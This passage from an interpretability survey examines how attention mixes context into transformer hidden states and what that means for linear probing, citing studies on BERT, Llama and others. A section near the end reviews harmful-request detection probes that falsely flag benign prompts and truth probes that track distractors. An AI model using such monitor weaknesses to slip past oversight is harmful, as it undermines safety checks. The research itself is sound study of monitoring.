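3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network and layer normalization, to get an alternative state at i.
4. Record the cosine distance between the two states as the score of j for i.
5. Repeat for every j. To compare sources, divide the scores for i by their sum.

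The method zeroes only the values of j because deleting j's hidden state from the layer's input would also change its key, which would change how position i distributes its attention over all the other tokens. The measurement would then reflect both the loss of j's content and the changed attention pattern.

In the worked example, zeroing the value of "lawyers" changes the state of "questioned" from (1, 0.7) to (1, 0). The cosine between these states is 0.82, so the mixing score is 0.18. If the attention weight were 0.05 instead of 0.7, the score would be about 0.001, but a linear probe would identify the subject's number perfectly in both cases. A probe can therefore still find the content when the mixing score is low.

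To test the method, Mohebbi and colleagues used 4,276 sentences in which one cue word determines a grammatical choice, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" requires "do". They masked the target word, so its position began with no information about number, and BERT had to bring it in from the cue. At each layer, they measured how much of the value-zeroing score at the masked position went to the cue, and how well a probe could tell from the hidden state there whether the answer was singular or plural.

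They scored the probe by compression, which is the number of bits needed to list the labels by guessing, divided by the number needed with the probe's help. A useless probe scores 1. The table gives the rank correlation across layers between the probe's score and each method's score for the cue, where 1 means that the two rank the layers identically:

| Method | Original BERT | BERT fine-tuned on the task |
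|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Weights times length of the copied vectors | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| The same, with the carried-over state and normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Value zeroing correlates best with the probe's score, but the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. BERT-base has only 12 layers, so each correlation is computed from few points. The probe's score also rises steadily with depth, as one would expect if content accumulates, so any measure that tends to rise with depth will correlate with it. A better test is whether the probe improves at the layers where the cue's content arrives. In the fine-tuned model, the probe's compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and value zeroing gave the cue higher scores at the same layers.

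The strongly negative result for the gradient methods in this comparison does not directly apply to Hidden Token Attribution, because those methods take derivatives of the model's answer, while Brunner's team took derivatives of the hidden states.

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied value zeroing layer by layer to fine-tuned models, again scaling the scores for each context to sum to one. Such scores rank the sources but cannot show how much context a state holds in total. The method also leaves the carried-over state intact, so it cannot separate what that state originally received from "lawyers" and from "judge".

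### Upper and lower layers in newer models

Evidence from more recent models is less direct. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) removes the query and key matrices from the highest layers of four models to reduce the compute needed to run them. Without these matrices, a layer cannot compute attention weights between positions, so each position transforms only its own state and receives no information from other tokens in that layer. The method rescales what remains by a factor chosen for each layer.

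Pruning attention heads this way in the top 8 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers lowered accuracy from 70.6 to 61.5 percent on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and from 49.7 to 36.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The average score over five tasks in which the model generates an answer fell from 43.1 to 31.1. Four other pruning methods that removed the same share of heads lowered that average to between 12.6 and 20.6.

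These models evidently gather much of the context they need before the top quarter of the layers, which fits the idea that lower layers do much of the copying. Liu and Liu's explanation is that the states of different tokens become more alike with depth, so their queries and keys do too, and attention approaches a plain average that cannot single out any token. But the experiment measures how much performance depends on attention in the top layers, so it does not give the share of context in a layer-2 state. The losses also show that the top layers still bring in something useful.

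### Content that fades, returns or disappears

Hidden states also lose information, including information about their own tokens. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on the same data for three tasks: translation, predicting the next token, and filling in masked tokens as BERT does. They collected the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted each layer's states into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated how much information a state's cluster gives about its token.

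Information about the current token declined with depth in the next-token model, and declined much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita, Sennrich and Titov infer that the recovered information comes from other tokens in the context. If they are right, a probe that identifies a token from its state near the top of a masked model may be relying partly on information from the surrounding words.

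This result is in some tension with Brunner's, in which BERT's tokens became gradually harder to identify from the first layer to the last. However, Voita, Sennrich and Titov used clusters over the whole dataset, while Brunner and colleagues used a lookup within one example. The training also differed, since BERT had the additional task of judging whether one sentence follows another. Brunner and colleagues suspected that this second task explains the unusual behaviour of BERT's last layer. Voita, Sennrich and Titov also warn that mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of entries.

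In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it and the one after it. The probes chose from the model's entire vocabulary, 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose.

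At the last token of a name or a word that the tokenizer had split, probe accuracy fell abruptly in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, probes could soon recover neither "Star" nor "Wars" from the hidden state of "Wars". Feucht and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign of a process that combines the pieces into a single item with its own meaning. They then searched for such items by looking for token sequences whose probe accuracy falls between layers 1 and 9. Of the sequences they found for Llama-2-7b in Wikipedia articles, 44.9 percent were split words or names. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent were, and many of the rest were longer phrases or fragments, so word boundaries are a poor guide to where the drop will occur.

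When the subject of a factual prompt was one token long, the probes recovered the token before it at rates near 100 percent in Llama-2-7b. This information is linearly decodable but irrelevant, unless the probe is meant to identify the previous word. How much a linear probe can recover about neighbouring words depends on the kind of token, so the amount can differ greatly between two words in the same sentence.

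"Erasure" may be too strong a word for what the probes show. Feucht and colleagues trained them on all kinds of tokens together, so accuracy would also fall if the model kept the identity of "Star" at the end of a name but stored it in a different direction there. They checked whether the probes had seen too few names in training, and found no comparable drop at the first and middle tokens of the same names. A general problem with names is therefore unlikely, but the format could still change at the last token.

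Removal in the strict sense also occurs. In gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer, one head in the first layer writes a direction into the hidden state, and six heads in the third layer write roughly its negative. Over 300 texts, the direction stayed at nearly full strength through the second layer and then fell to almost nothing. Most of the removal stops when the six heads do not receive the first head's output, so they are responding to what that head wrote. This confirms the clean-up that Elhage and colleagues had only seen hints of. However, the removed content seems to be about position in the text, and one case in a tiny model does not show that large models routinely remove words they have copied.

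### A theorem that nothing is lost

A recent mathematical result seems to contradict all talk of loss. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a causal language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. Writing r(s; θ) for the final-layer state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ, the claim is

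s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The last token's state would then determine the entire text before it.

The theorem assumes a decoder-only model with at least one attention head in each layer, a finite vocabulary and a finite context length. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the exponential function and the GELU activation satisfy. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

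The argument starts from two fixed prompts and the squared distance between their last states, viewed as a function of the weights:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

D is real-analytic because all its parts are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights have probability zero of falling in such a set. One choice of weights with D above zero is therefore enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, giving the two tokens different embeddings makes D positive. If they differ earlier, Nikolaou and colleagues set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies its identity. Training does not create collisions either, because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume to one with zero volume, except on another set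 of measure zero.

The proof thus relies on the same channel as the leakage hypothesis, since only an attention head can make the last token's state depend on an earlier token. The theorem is about the final layer, but it also implies that the states of all positions at any layer together determine the prompt, since the model computes the last token's final state from them. The same reasoning should work for a single state at an intermediate layer, because the first few layers of a transformer are themselves a small transformer. At layer 0, the last token's state does not determine the prompt, because an embedding depends on the token alone.

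Experiments support this from the first layer on. Nikolaou and colleagues collected last-token states for 100,000 prompts and compared all pairs, about 5 billion of them. The smallest distances they found in four of the models were:

| Model | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
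| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Two states counted as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and no pair came close. A second test added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. It compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and also found no collisions. The distances grow with depth, but they are not scaled by the length of the state vectors, so some of that growth could come from longer vectors.

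### From hidden states back to text

The same paper turns the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. It recovers the tokens from left to right, running the model on the tokens found so far plus a candidate for the next one, until a candidate reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

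However, SIPIT needs the states at all positions. By the time it reaches "judge", it has already recovered "The lawyers questioned the" and only has to identify one more token. Its success therefore shows that each state identifies its own token once the preceding text is known, not that "lawyers" can be extracted from the state of "judge" alone. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from a single final state is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work.

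Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied where such reconstruction fails. They also used GPT-2 Small and the states of all positions, with 10-token prompts. Their method adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent until it reproduces the observed state, then looks for the matching real token. It recovered 66.9 percent of prompts exactly with a moderate search, and 97.5 percent with twice as many optimization steps and five times as many candidates. The remaining errors were mostly near misses. Frequent words and punctuation such as "the", "and" and the comma failed most often, because their embeddings lie in a crowded region where a small error leads to the wrong neighbour.

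The error curves also show this mixing. When the method chose a wrong token, the mismatch between reconstructed and observed states jumped at that position and kept accumulating at later positions, even where the later tokens were right. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction. Later states therefore depend on the identity of earlier tokens, even common ones such as "the".

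### Recoverable in principle, readable in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that information a probe fails to find is still in the hidden state. This is true for the models their theorem covers, so Llama's "erased" tokens still have some effect on the hidden state. But a linear probe may not be able to use that effect, even if it is enough to distinguish two prompts.

In the earlier example with two nouns, the verb's state took four distinct values and so determined the number of both nouns, but the best linear probe got the object's number right in only three cases out of four. With thousands of possible words at each of hundreds of earlier positions, a linear probe could do as badly or worse on most of what the state determines.

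The size of the difference between states also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest first-layer states in the comparison were 0.001 apart. An algorithm with access to the model's weights can distinguish states that close by testing candidates against the observed state. A linear probe needs one direction that separates the labels over thousands of sentences, while everything else in the states varies too. Finding that direction may take far more examples than the researcher has, and it may not exist.

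The theorem also limits what a probe's success can mean. If the last state determines the whole preceding text, it determines every property of that text, including ones irrelevant to the current word, such as the first letter of the third sentence or the number of commas so far. A probe with unlimited power and enough data could recover any of these properties, so finding that a state contains one in principle tells us nothing new about the model. A probing experiment can, however, show whether a restricted probe can extract it.

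## Experiments that probe one word for information about another

To test directly how much context affects probing results, researchers can train a probe on one word's hidden state to predict a property of a different word. Measures of mixing can't determine this effect, because a hidden state can depend on other tokens in ways that no simple probe can detect. Klafka and Ettinger ran this test for every position in a five-word sentence, and a later team has used their data to test newer models.

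### Five positions, five probes

All of Klafka and Ettinger's basic sentences have the form "The lawyer questioned the judge". For the subject and the object, the probes predicted number, gender (as in "waiter" and "waitress") and animacy (as in "turtle" and "car"). For the verb, they predicted tense, whether the verb describes a change or a state, and whether it also has an intransitive use, as "melted" does in "the ice melted". Every task had two labels. Klafka and Ettinger trained a separate probe for each position, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and repeated the training 50 times to see how much the scores varied. Smaller and larger networks gave similar results. The GloVe check held for every task, so a probe that succeeded at another position must have used context.

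They compared BERT-base, the first GPT and ELMo. ELMo is a slightly older model made of recurrent networks, which pass a running memory from word to word and have no attention heads.

Information about the subject was spread most evenly in GPT, where probes recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from every later word, with a slight decline towards the end of the sentence. In BERT, probes recovered the subject's number and animacy well from all five positions, but recovered its gender almost perfectly only from the subject itself. From the other words, they got gender right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In ELMo, probes recovered the subject's gender poorly from the subject and its determiner but well from the verb onwards. Information about the verb was generally harder to recover than information about the nouns, and in BERT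 tense was the hardest of all.

In GPT, probes predicted the subject's animacy more accurately from the verb and the object than from the subject itself. They even recovered more information about the subject than about the object from the object noun's state. Causal attention may explain this. Klafka and Ettinger probed the final layer, where the state of the subject "lawyer" is used only to predict the next word. Attention heads at the verb "questioned" read the subject's state at lower layers, where its animacy may have been easier to find. A low score at a word's own position in the last layer is therefore weak evidence about what the model represented at that position in earlier layers.

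ELMo's recurrent networks spread information about grammatical number across the sentence about as widely as BERT did. A word's state can therefore carry a neighbour's properties even in a model without attention, although in BERT and GPT attention heads are the only channel for those properties.

The words in these sentences are close together, which might explain why so much information passes between them. Klafka and Ettinger therefore lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The patterns for BERT and GPT hardly changed, while ELMo's representation of the object held much less information about the subject's number.

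They also had probes identify the subject, verb or object from a list of 30 words, where guessing would be right 3 percent of the time. Accuracy was far above that but well below 100 percent. Information about the subject's identity was spread fairly evenly across the sentence in BERT and was strongest at the second "the" in GPT.

The identity test helps address a weakness of the main experiment. Each task used only 100 target words, so if the same nouns appeared in the training and test sentences, a probe could do well by identifying the noun and memorizing its label. But the probes recovered number almost perfectly and identity much less well, so they are unlikely to have relied only on identity to recover number.

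### Llama with and without a view of later words

In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the same data through two causal models of the Llama family, Sheared-Llama with 1.3 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They also tested versions from LLM2Vec, whose developers let every token attend to the whole input and then trained the models further to fill in masked tokens. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which a probe at each position correctly predicted whether the subject was animate. In the last two rows, the model processed the probed word without the rest of the sentence.

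| Model | First "the" | Subject | Verb | Second "the" | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 94.2 | 100 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Sheared-Llama, causal | 54.7 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| Sheared-Llama, bidirectional | 97.6 | 97.6 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 2, causal | 54.7 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 2, bidirectional | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 89.7 |
| BERT-base, word alone | 50.7 | 100 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 52.7 |
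| Sheared-Llama, causal, word alone | 48.2 | 100 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 49.9 |

The first column nearly shows directly that attention is the channel. In the causal models, the first "the" cannot receive information from the subject, and the probe fails. When the word can attend to words on its right, the same probe is almost always correct. The extra training cannot fully explain this, because the retrained Sheared-Llama also scored near chance (51.8 percent) on "the" alone.

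The 54.7 percent in the causal rows probably doesn't reflect even weak success. Both causal models got exactly this score, which is what would happen if the state of "the" never varied, so the probe always gave the same answer, and 54.7 percent of the test sentences had that label. Differences of a few points near chance therefore mean little in these data.

A linear probe is enough to read the subject's animacy from a later word. In causal Sheared-Llama, logistic regression scored 99.9 percent at the verb and 95.9 percent at the object. The oddity that Klafka and Ettinger found in GPT did not recur, since probes of both Llama models scored perfectly or almost perfectly on each noun's animacy at the noun itself.

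In the models retrained with bidirectional attention, information about the subject faded with distance. In Sheared-Llama, a probe on the object identified the subject's animacy with 76.6 percent accuracy. Further training with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give related sentences similar vectors and unrelated ones different vectors, largely reversed this loss. After the supervised form of this training, the accuracy in Sheared-Llama rose to 99.3 percent. How much a word's state reveals about its neighbours thus depends on what the model was last trained to do, even when the architecture and the sentence stay the same.

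The results without context are different when the property belongs to the probed word. Feng and colleagues also trained probes to judge whether a verb describes an action with a natural endpoint, as "build a house" does. Probes on BERT-base reached 82.9 percent with the full sentence and 74.8 percent with the verb alone. For whether the verb describes something lasting, the figures were 91.7 and 83.0 percent. The verb alone therefore provided most of the information these probes used. The remaining eight or nine points could come from how the model represents the verb's meaning in its sentence, or from traces of other words that the probe used to infer the property itself.

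Neither team's results establish leakage in low layers. Feng and colleagues probed only the last layer, and Klafka and Ettinger probed no lower than the second-to-last, where they saw the same patterns. Neighbouring words may be easier to read from a lower layer. Feucht and colleagues found that, at the last token of a name or a split word in two Llama models, probes lost the ability to identify the preceding tokens in the early layers. Klafka and Ettinger chose nouns and verbs that are single tokens in their models, so the same loss need not occur there, but a low score in a top layer does not rule out a higher one further down.

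### What a fixed question picks up at each layer

In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) took 50 well-known facts and had ChatGPT write, for each one, 100 passages that supported the fact and 100 that supported a false alternative. For example, some passages described Mike Flanagan as a film director and others as a graphic designer. They then gave Llama 2 one passage followed by the question "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?" and trained a linear probe to predict, from the state of a single question token, which kind of passage had come before. They trained a separate probe for each token and each layer, using 80 percent of the passages for training and the rest for testing.

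Because the question never changes, anything a probe finds at a token such as "occupation" must have come from the passage. The passages also strongly affected the model's answers. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the true answer 80.6 percent of the time after true passages and 6.1 percent after false ones.

Accuracy was a poor measure here because it was often close to its maximum. Ju and colleagues used a measure of usable information instead:

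I(R → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

R is the hidden state and Y is the kind of passage. H(Y) is the label's average surprisal, in bits, under the best linear probe given an empty input, and H(Y | R) is the same quantity for a probe given the hidden state. The difference, H(Y) − H(Y | R), is at most 1 bit when the two kinds of passage are equally common. It can fall below zero when a probe fits its training passages but does worse than guessing on new ones. This is a serious risk with 160 training passages per fact and hidden states with thousands of entries.

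In the lower layers, tokens that name the subject or the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", carried clearly more usable information about the passage than tokens such as "What". The gap shrank with depth, and in the upper layers the other tokens carried more. Averaged over all 50 facts, the usable information at the last token of the question rose with depth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, it rose slowly and dropped in the last few layers.

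Ju and colleagues attribute the spread to attention but say they have no proof of the mechanism. Induction heads are one possible explanation for the early lead of the entity tokens, because "Flanagan" appears in both the passage and the question, while "What" usually appears only in the question.

A probe could also separate true passages from false ones by detecting their general topic rather than any knowledge of the facts, since passages about a film director and a graphic designer differ in vocabulary throughout. Ju and colleagues ran a second experiment that is less open to this objection. They invented four random ten-character passwords, had ChatGPT write 100 passages giving each one as the password of "the president's laptop", and asked the probed model for the password, so the general topic was always the same. In the 13-billion-parameter model, intermediate layers held less usable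 information about the passwords than about the known facts, but this information again appeared at the word "password" before it appeared at most other tokens.

Ju and colleagues also state the leakage hypothesis outright. For the question about Flanagan, they made separate heatmaps for the outputs of whole layers, feed-forward networks and attention heads. The attention heatmap looked disorderly. They suggest that heads had spread irrelevant information in the lower layers, "causing a slight disruption in probing results". This was their explanation for one heatmap for one question, and they did not test it, for example by removing the suspected content. The disorder appeared in what attention adds at each layer, while most layer-wise probing uses the running sum after the whole layer. In that sum, most tokens reached high and stable values in the upper layers, so even in this example the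 disruption had little visible effect on the states that researchers normally probe.

### Adding irrelevant passages

Ju and colleagues did manipulate irrelevant content in another experiment. They placed up to five irrelevant passages between the one with the password and the question, and probed the last token of the question in the 70-billion model, which has 80 layers. With four passwords, the maximum is 2 bits. The table shows averages over groups of five layers:

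| Irrelevant passages | Layers 0–4 | 25–29 | 30–34 | 35–39 | 40–44 | 45–49 | 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.83 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.07 | −0.44 | −0.56 | −0.53 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.44 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 0.43 |

The password became readable from about layer 25 without irrelevant passages but only from about layer 40 with them, even though the model still answered almost perfectly. A value of −0.56 means that the probe typically gives the right password a probability of about 17 percent, compared with 25 percent from guessing.

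Ju and colleagues describe a gradual decline in usable information as irrelevant passages accumulate, but most of the decline appears to come with the first passage. At layers 35 to 39, the first passage reduced usable information by 1.19 bits, and the next four together reduced it by another 0.33. At layers 40 to 44, usable information was higher with three or five irrelevant passages than with none.

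Ju and colleagues conclude that the model stores irrelevant content in directions that overlap with those of the password, so that the two interfere. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which heads bring the password to the last token later when it is further back in the text. The extra passages added distance as well as content, and the study did not compare them with neutral filler of the same length. Its only test of position inserted up to three line breaks before the question and found that probes could not recover the number of breaks. This provides little evidence about the effect of a shift of several passages.

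The location of the damage also doesn't fit the leakage hypothesis. Ju and colleagues measured a large effect of irrelevant context on probing in the middle layers of the model. In the lowest 25 layers, usable information at the last token never averaged more than 0.07 bits even without irrelevant passages, so there was little to disrupt.

### Where and when the content arrives

In other experiments that vary both layer and position, content arrives at very different depths. The earliest movement is within words that the tokenizer has split. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced how twelve models reassemble such words in English. In layer 1, a few heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token into the last piece of the word, and the feed-forward network combines it with that piece's own embedding. A single direction in an early layer predicts whether the model will have assembled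 the word by the final layer. On natural text, the prediction scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Heads thus bring readable content into low layers, but this content comes from the same word, and a representation of that word ought to include it.

*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* provides poor evidence that content from other words arrives suddenly at layer 2. Its probes for the sentence pattern rose from chance at layer 1 to over 90 percent at layer 2, a broader spread that would be more telling if the layer-1 figure were easier to believe. In one of the four patterns ("He fought his way to the top"), the object is always the word "way", so a probe on the object should recognize these sentences from that word alone. Even if it guessed on the other three patterns, it would score 50 percent overall, not 25. The study also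 used only 800 sentences and included no runs without context.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, place the transfer of a noun's number to its verb higher up, between layers 3 and 8 of BERT. To track only the information that the model uses, they trained linear probes to find number in the hidden states, projected out the directions the probes relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could find number. Then they checked whether BERT could still choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys [...] to the movies". BERT relied on separate subspaces for noun number and verb number, and most of the information reached the verb indirectly, through other tokens.

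The separate subspaces are relevant to whether a verb's state merely holds a loose copy of its subject's number. At least in these sentences, BERT uses a form of number specific to verbs, which it needs to choose the right ending. Klafka and Ettinger's past-tense verbs have no such ending, so the finding may not apply to them. Lasri and colleagues also found that a single linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together recovered nearly all the information about number, even though the model does not use a shared encoding, so a probe alone can settle little here.

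*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) probed speech models for whether words were singular or plural. The words sounded the same in both forms, so the model needed a cue word elsewhere in the sentence. In two XLSR models, accuracy spiked in the middle layers, notably layer 10, where the cue word also contributed most to the probed word's state. In the Whisper encoders, accuracy rose gradually.

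The tokens that collect context also differ between models, so a researcher can't assume that a full stop or a comma plays the same role in a new one. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that determiners and punctuation carry a surprising amount of context, and that deleting such tokens lowered scores on two standard tests even when they deleted only irrelevant ones. These results fit the late rise of tokens such as the colon in Ju's experiments. But *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), which intervened on punctuation layer by layer, found it necessary and sufficient for preserving performance in several layers of GPT-2, much less so in DeepSeek and not at all in Gemma.

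Some information remains most useful to a probe at the tokens that mark it. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021), probes for the tense of a sentence's main verb drew heavily on verb endings such as "-ed" at every layer, even though they could have relied on other tokens. The same study gives a clear example of relevant context entering a token's state. BERT's tokenizer uses the same piece for the "-s" in "reads" and the "-s" in "books", so the two start out identical, but their states form separate clusters after the first few layers.

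*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) tried to test directly whether information is tied to one position. The model continued number sequences while linear probes at each layer looked for the first difference between numbers at token 27 and for the last number at token 57. The first difference was readable at every layer, but the last number became harder to read with depth. The study also swapped the positions, training probes to find the first difference at token 57 and the last number at token 27. Only the probe at token 57 can show that information spread from one position to the other, because Llama is causal and token 27 never receives anything from token 57. The probe at token 27 could succeed only if the earlier numbers already made the last one predictable.

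Most of these experiments probe one word for another word's properties. A researcher who probes a word for its own properties needs to know how much the neighbouring words affect the score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this directly for spelling. Although context cannot change a word's spelling, accuracy at the word's own token varied slightly with the text before it, by up to about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study's main measurements at that token all use the same opening, "The word", which holds this influence constant but does not remove it.

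## How imported content raises or lowers a probe's accuracy

Imported content can raise or lower a probe's accuracy, and by much more than it did for spelling. A simple model of the probe's score shows the direction of the effect and how large it can get.

### A model of the score

Let y be the label the probe should predict, coded as +1 or −1. Let z be a feature that attention heads have brought in from another token, coded the same way. A linear probe turns the hidden state into a single number, which can be written as

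score = s·y + c·z + noise

Here s is the strength of the label along the probe's direction, and c is the strength of the imported feature along the same direction. The noise is the contribution of everything else in the state and follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The probe outputs +1 when the score is positive and −1 otherwise.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict y, whether a verb names an action or a state. Let z be whether the verb's subject is animate, which Klafka and Ettinger's probes could read almost perfectly from GPT's representation of the verb. In most text, y and z are correlated because people and animals perform actions more often than inanimate things do.

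If s = 0, the verb's state contains no information about the verb's own meaning. A probe can still reach about 90 percent accuracy if z agrees with y in 90 percent of the sentences, because it can predict y from animacy alone. (With c = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, accuracy is 88 percent.) Testing on held-out sentences from the same source does not reveal this reliance on animacy, since z agrees with y just as often there. Accuracy drops to 50 percent on a test set where animate and inanimate subjects are equally common with each kind of verb.

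A more typical state holds some information about both. With s = 1, no import and noise of standard deviation 1, the probe is right 84 percent of the time. An import with c = 1 that agrees with the label in 90 percent of the sentences raises accuracy on the original test to 93 percent. On balanced data, the same probe is right 74 percent of the time, ten points less than without the import.

### Probes for harmful requests

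This problem affects probes that detect harmful requests. Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in vocabulary as well as intent, so a word such as "kill" can serve as z. A probe that reads the last token of the prompt can use that word only if attention heads have moved information about it to that position.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested such probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of these prompts. Probes on the models' first, middle and last layers all did well on prompts like those in their training data and much worse on others, which the paper presents as further evidence that they rely on surface patterns. But performance can drop on new data for many reasons, so the false alarms are more specific evidence.

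If a probe does no better than a classifier given only the text, the words alone could explain its success. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes beat a text classifier on XSTest in all eight folds for all four model families, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Both the safe and the unsafe prompts in XSTest contain alarming words, so the probes must have used something beyond that vocabulary.

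Their lead shrank on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that other authors wrote using a different method. At the default threshold, probes on the base models flagged roughly a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. In the score model, s was probably above zero for these probes, but some of their success on XSTest came from features that correlate with the label in XSTest but not elsewhere.

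### Truth probes without labels

Labels at least tell a probe which feature to look for. Researchers who want to know what a model takes to be true often lack reliable labels, so Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on logical consistency alone. For each question, the method builds two prompts that differ only in the answer, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. It records the last token's state in each prompt and normalizes the two groups of states separately, to remove the effect of the answer word itself. Writing x⁺ and x⁻ for the two normalized states, it then trains a probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimize

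[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that truth is only one of many features that satisfy this requirement. If h is any yes-or-no property of the question, with values 1 and 0, then setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss exactly zero. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect a probe for truth rather than for any other property that the states encode.

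In one experiment, researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then ran them through Chinchilla, a causal model with 70 billion parameters. Contrast-consistent search predicted the reviews' sentiment no better than chance, as did two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. The two standard methods mostly recovered the random word instead. Contrast-consistent search recovered it perfectly in many of its 50 runs, each started from random weights.

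The random word was already at the probed position, and attention heads had to bring the review's sentiment there, so this is not quite leakage. A second experiment comes closer. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert, gave her opinion after the review (positive or negative, again at random), and ended with "I think it is" and the answer. The probed token was now the answer, so attention heads had to carry Alice's opinion to it. The unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, regardless of which layer of Chinchilla was probed. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

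The methods all depend on how the two states of a pair differ, so they could not have found a simple copy of Alice's opinion, which would be the same in both states and cancel out. Her opinion must have affected the state differently depending on the answer that followed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest one feature that depends on both her opinion and the answer, which is whether the answer repeats the word "positive" or "negative" from Alice's statement.

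The score model applies here if s and c refer to the difference between the two states, with y and z in separate directions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, so it follows z as soon as c is larger than s. Its accuracy on y then falls to 50 percent, even though a probe trained with labels could still read y. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. The reported scores are training accuracies, which tend to be too high, but they suggest that the states still contained information about the sentiment.

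In a third experiment, every prompt included the same added description of Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, although no prompt stated it. The other two methods stayed accurate. A distractor can therefore be something the model has inferred from the context, which would be much harder for a researcher to spot than a stray word.

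### Interference with a fixed readout

Imported content can also hide information that is present. Let s = c = 1, let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, and let z be independent of y. Without the import, the score is positive for 97.7 percent of the positive examples and negative for as many of the negative ones. With it, the score depends on whether z happens to agree with y:

- When they agree, the score is +2 or −2 plus noise, and the answer is almost always right.
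- When they disagree, y and z cancel out. Only noise is left, and the answer is right half the time.

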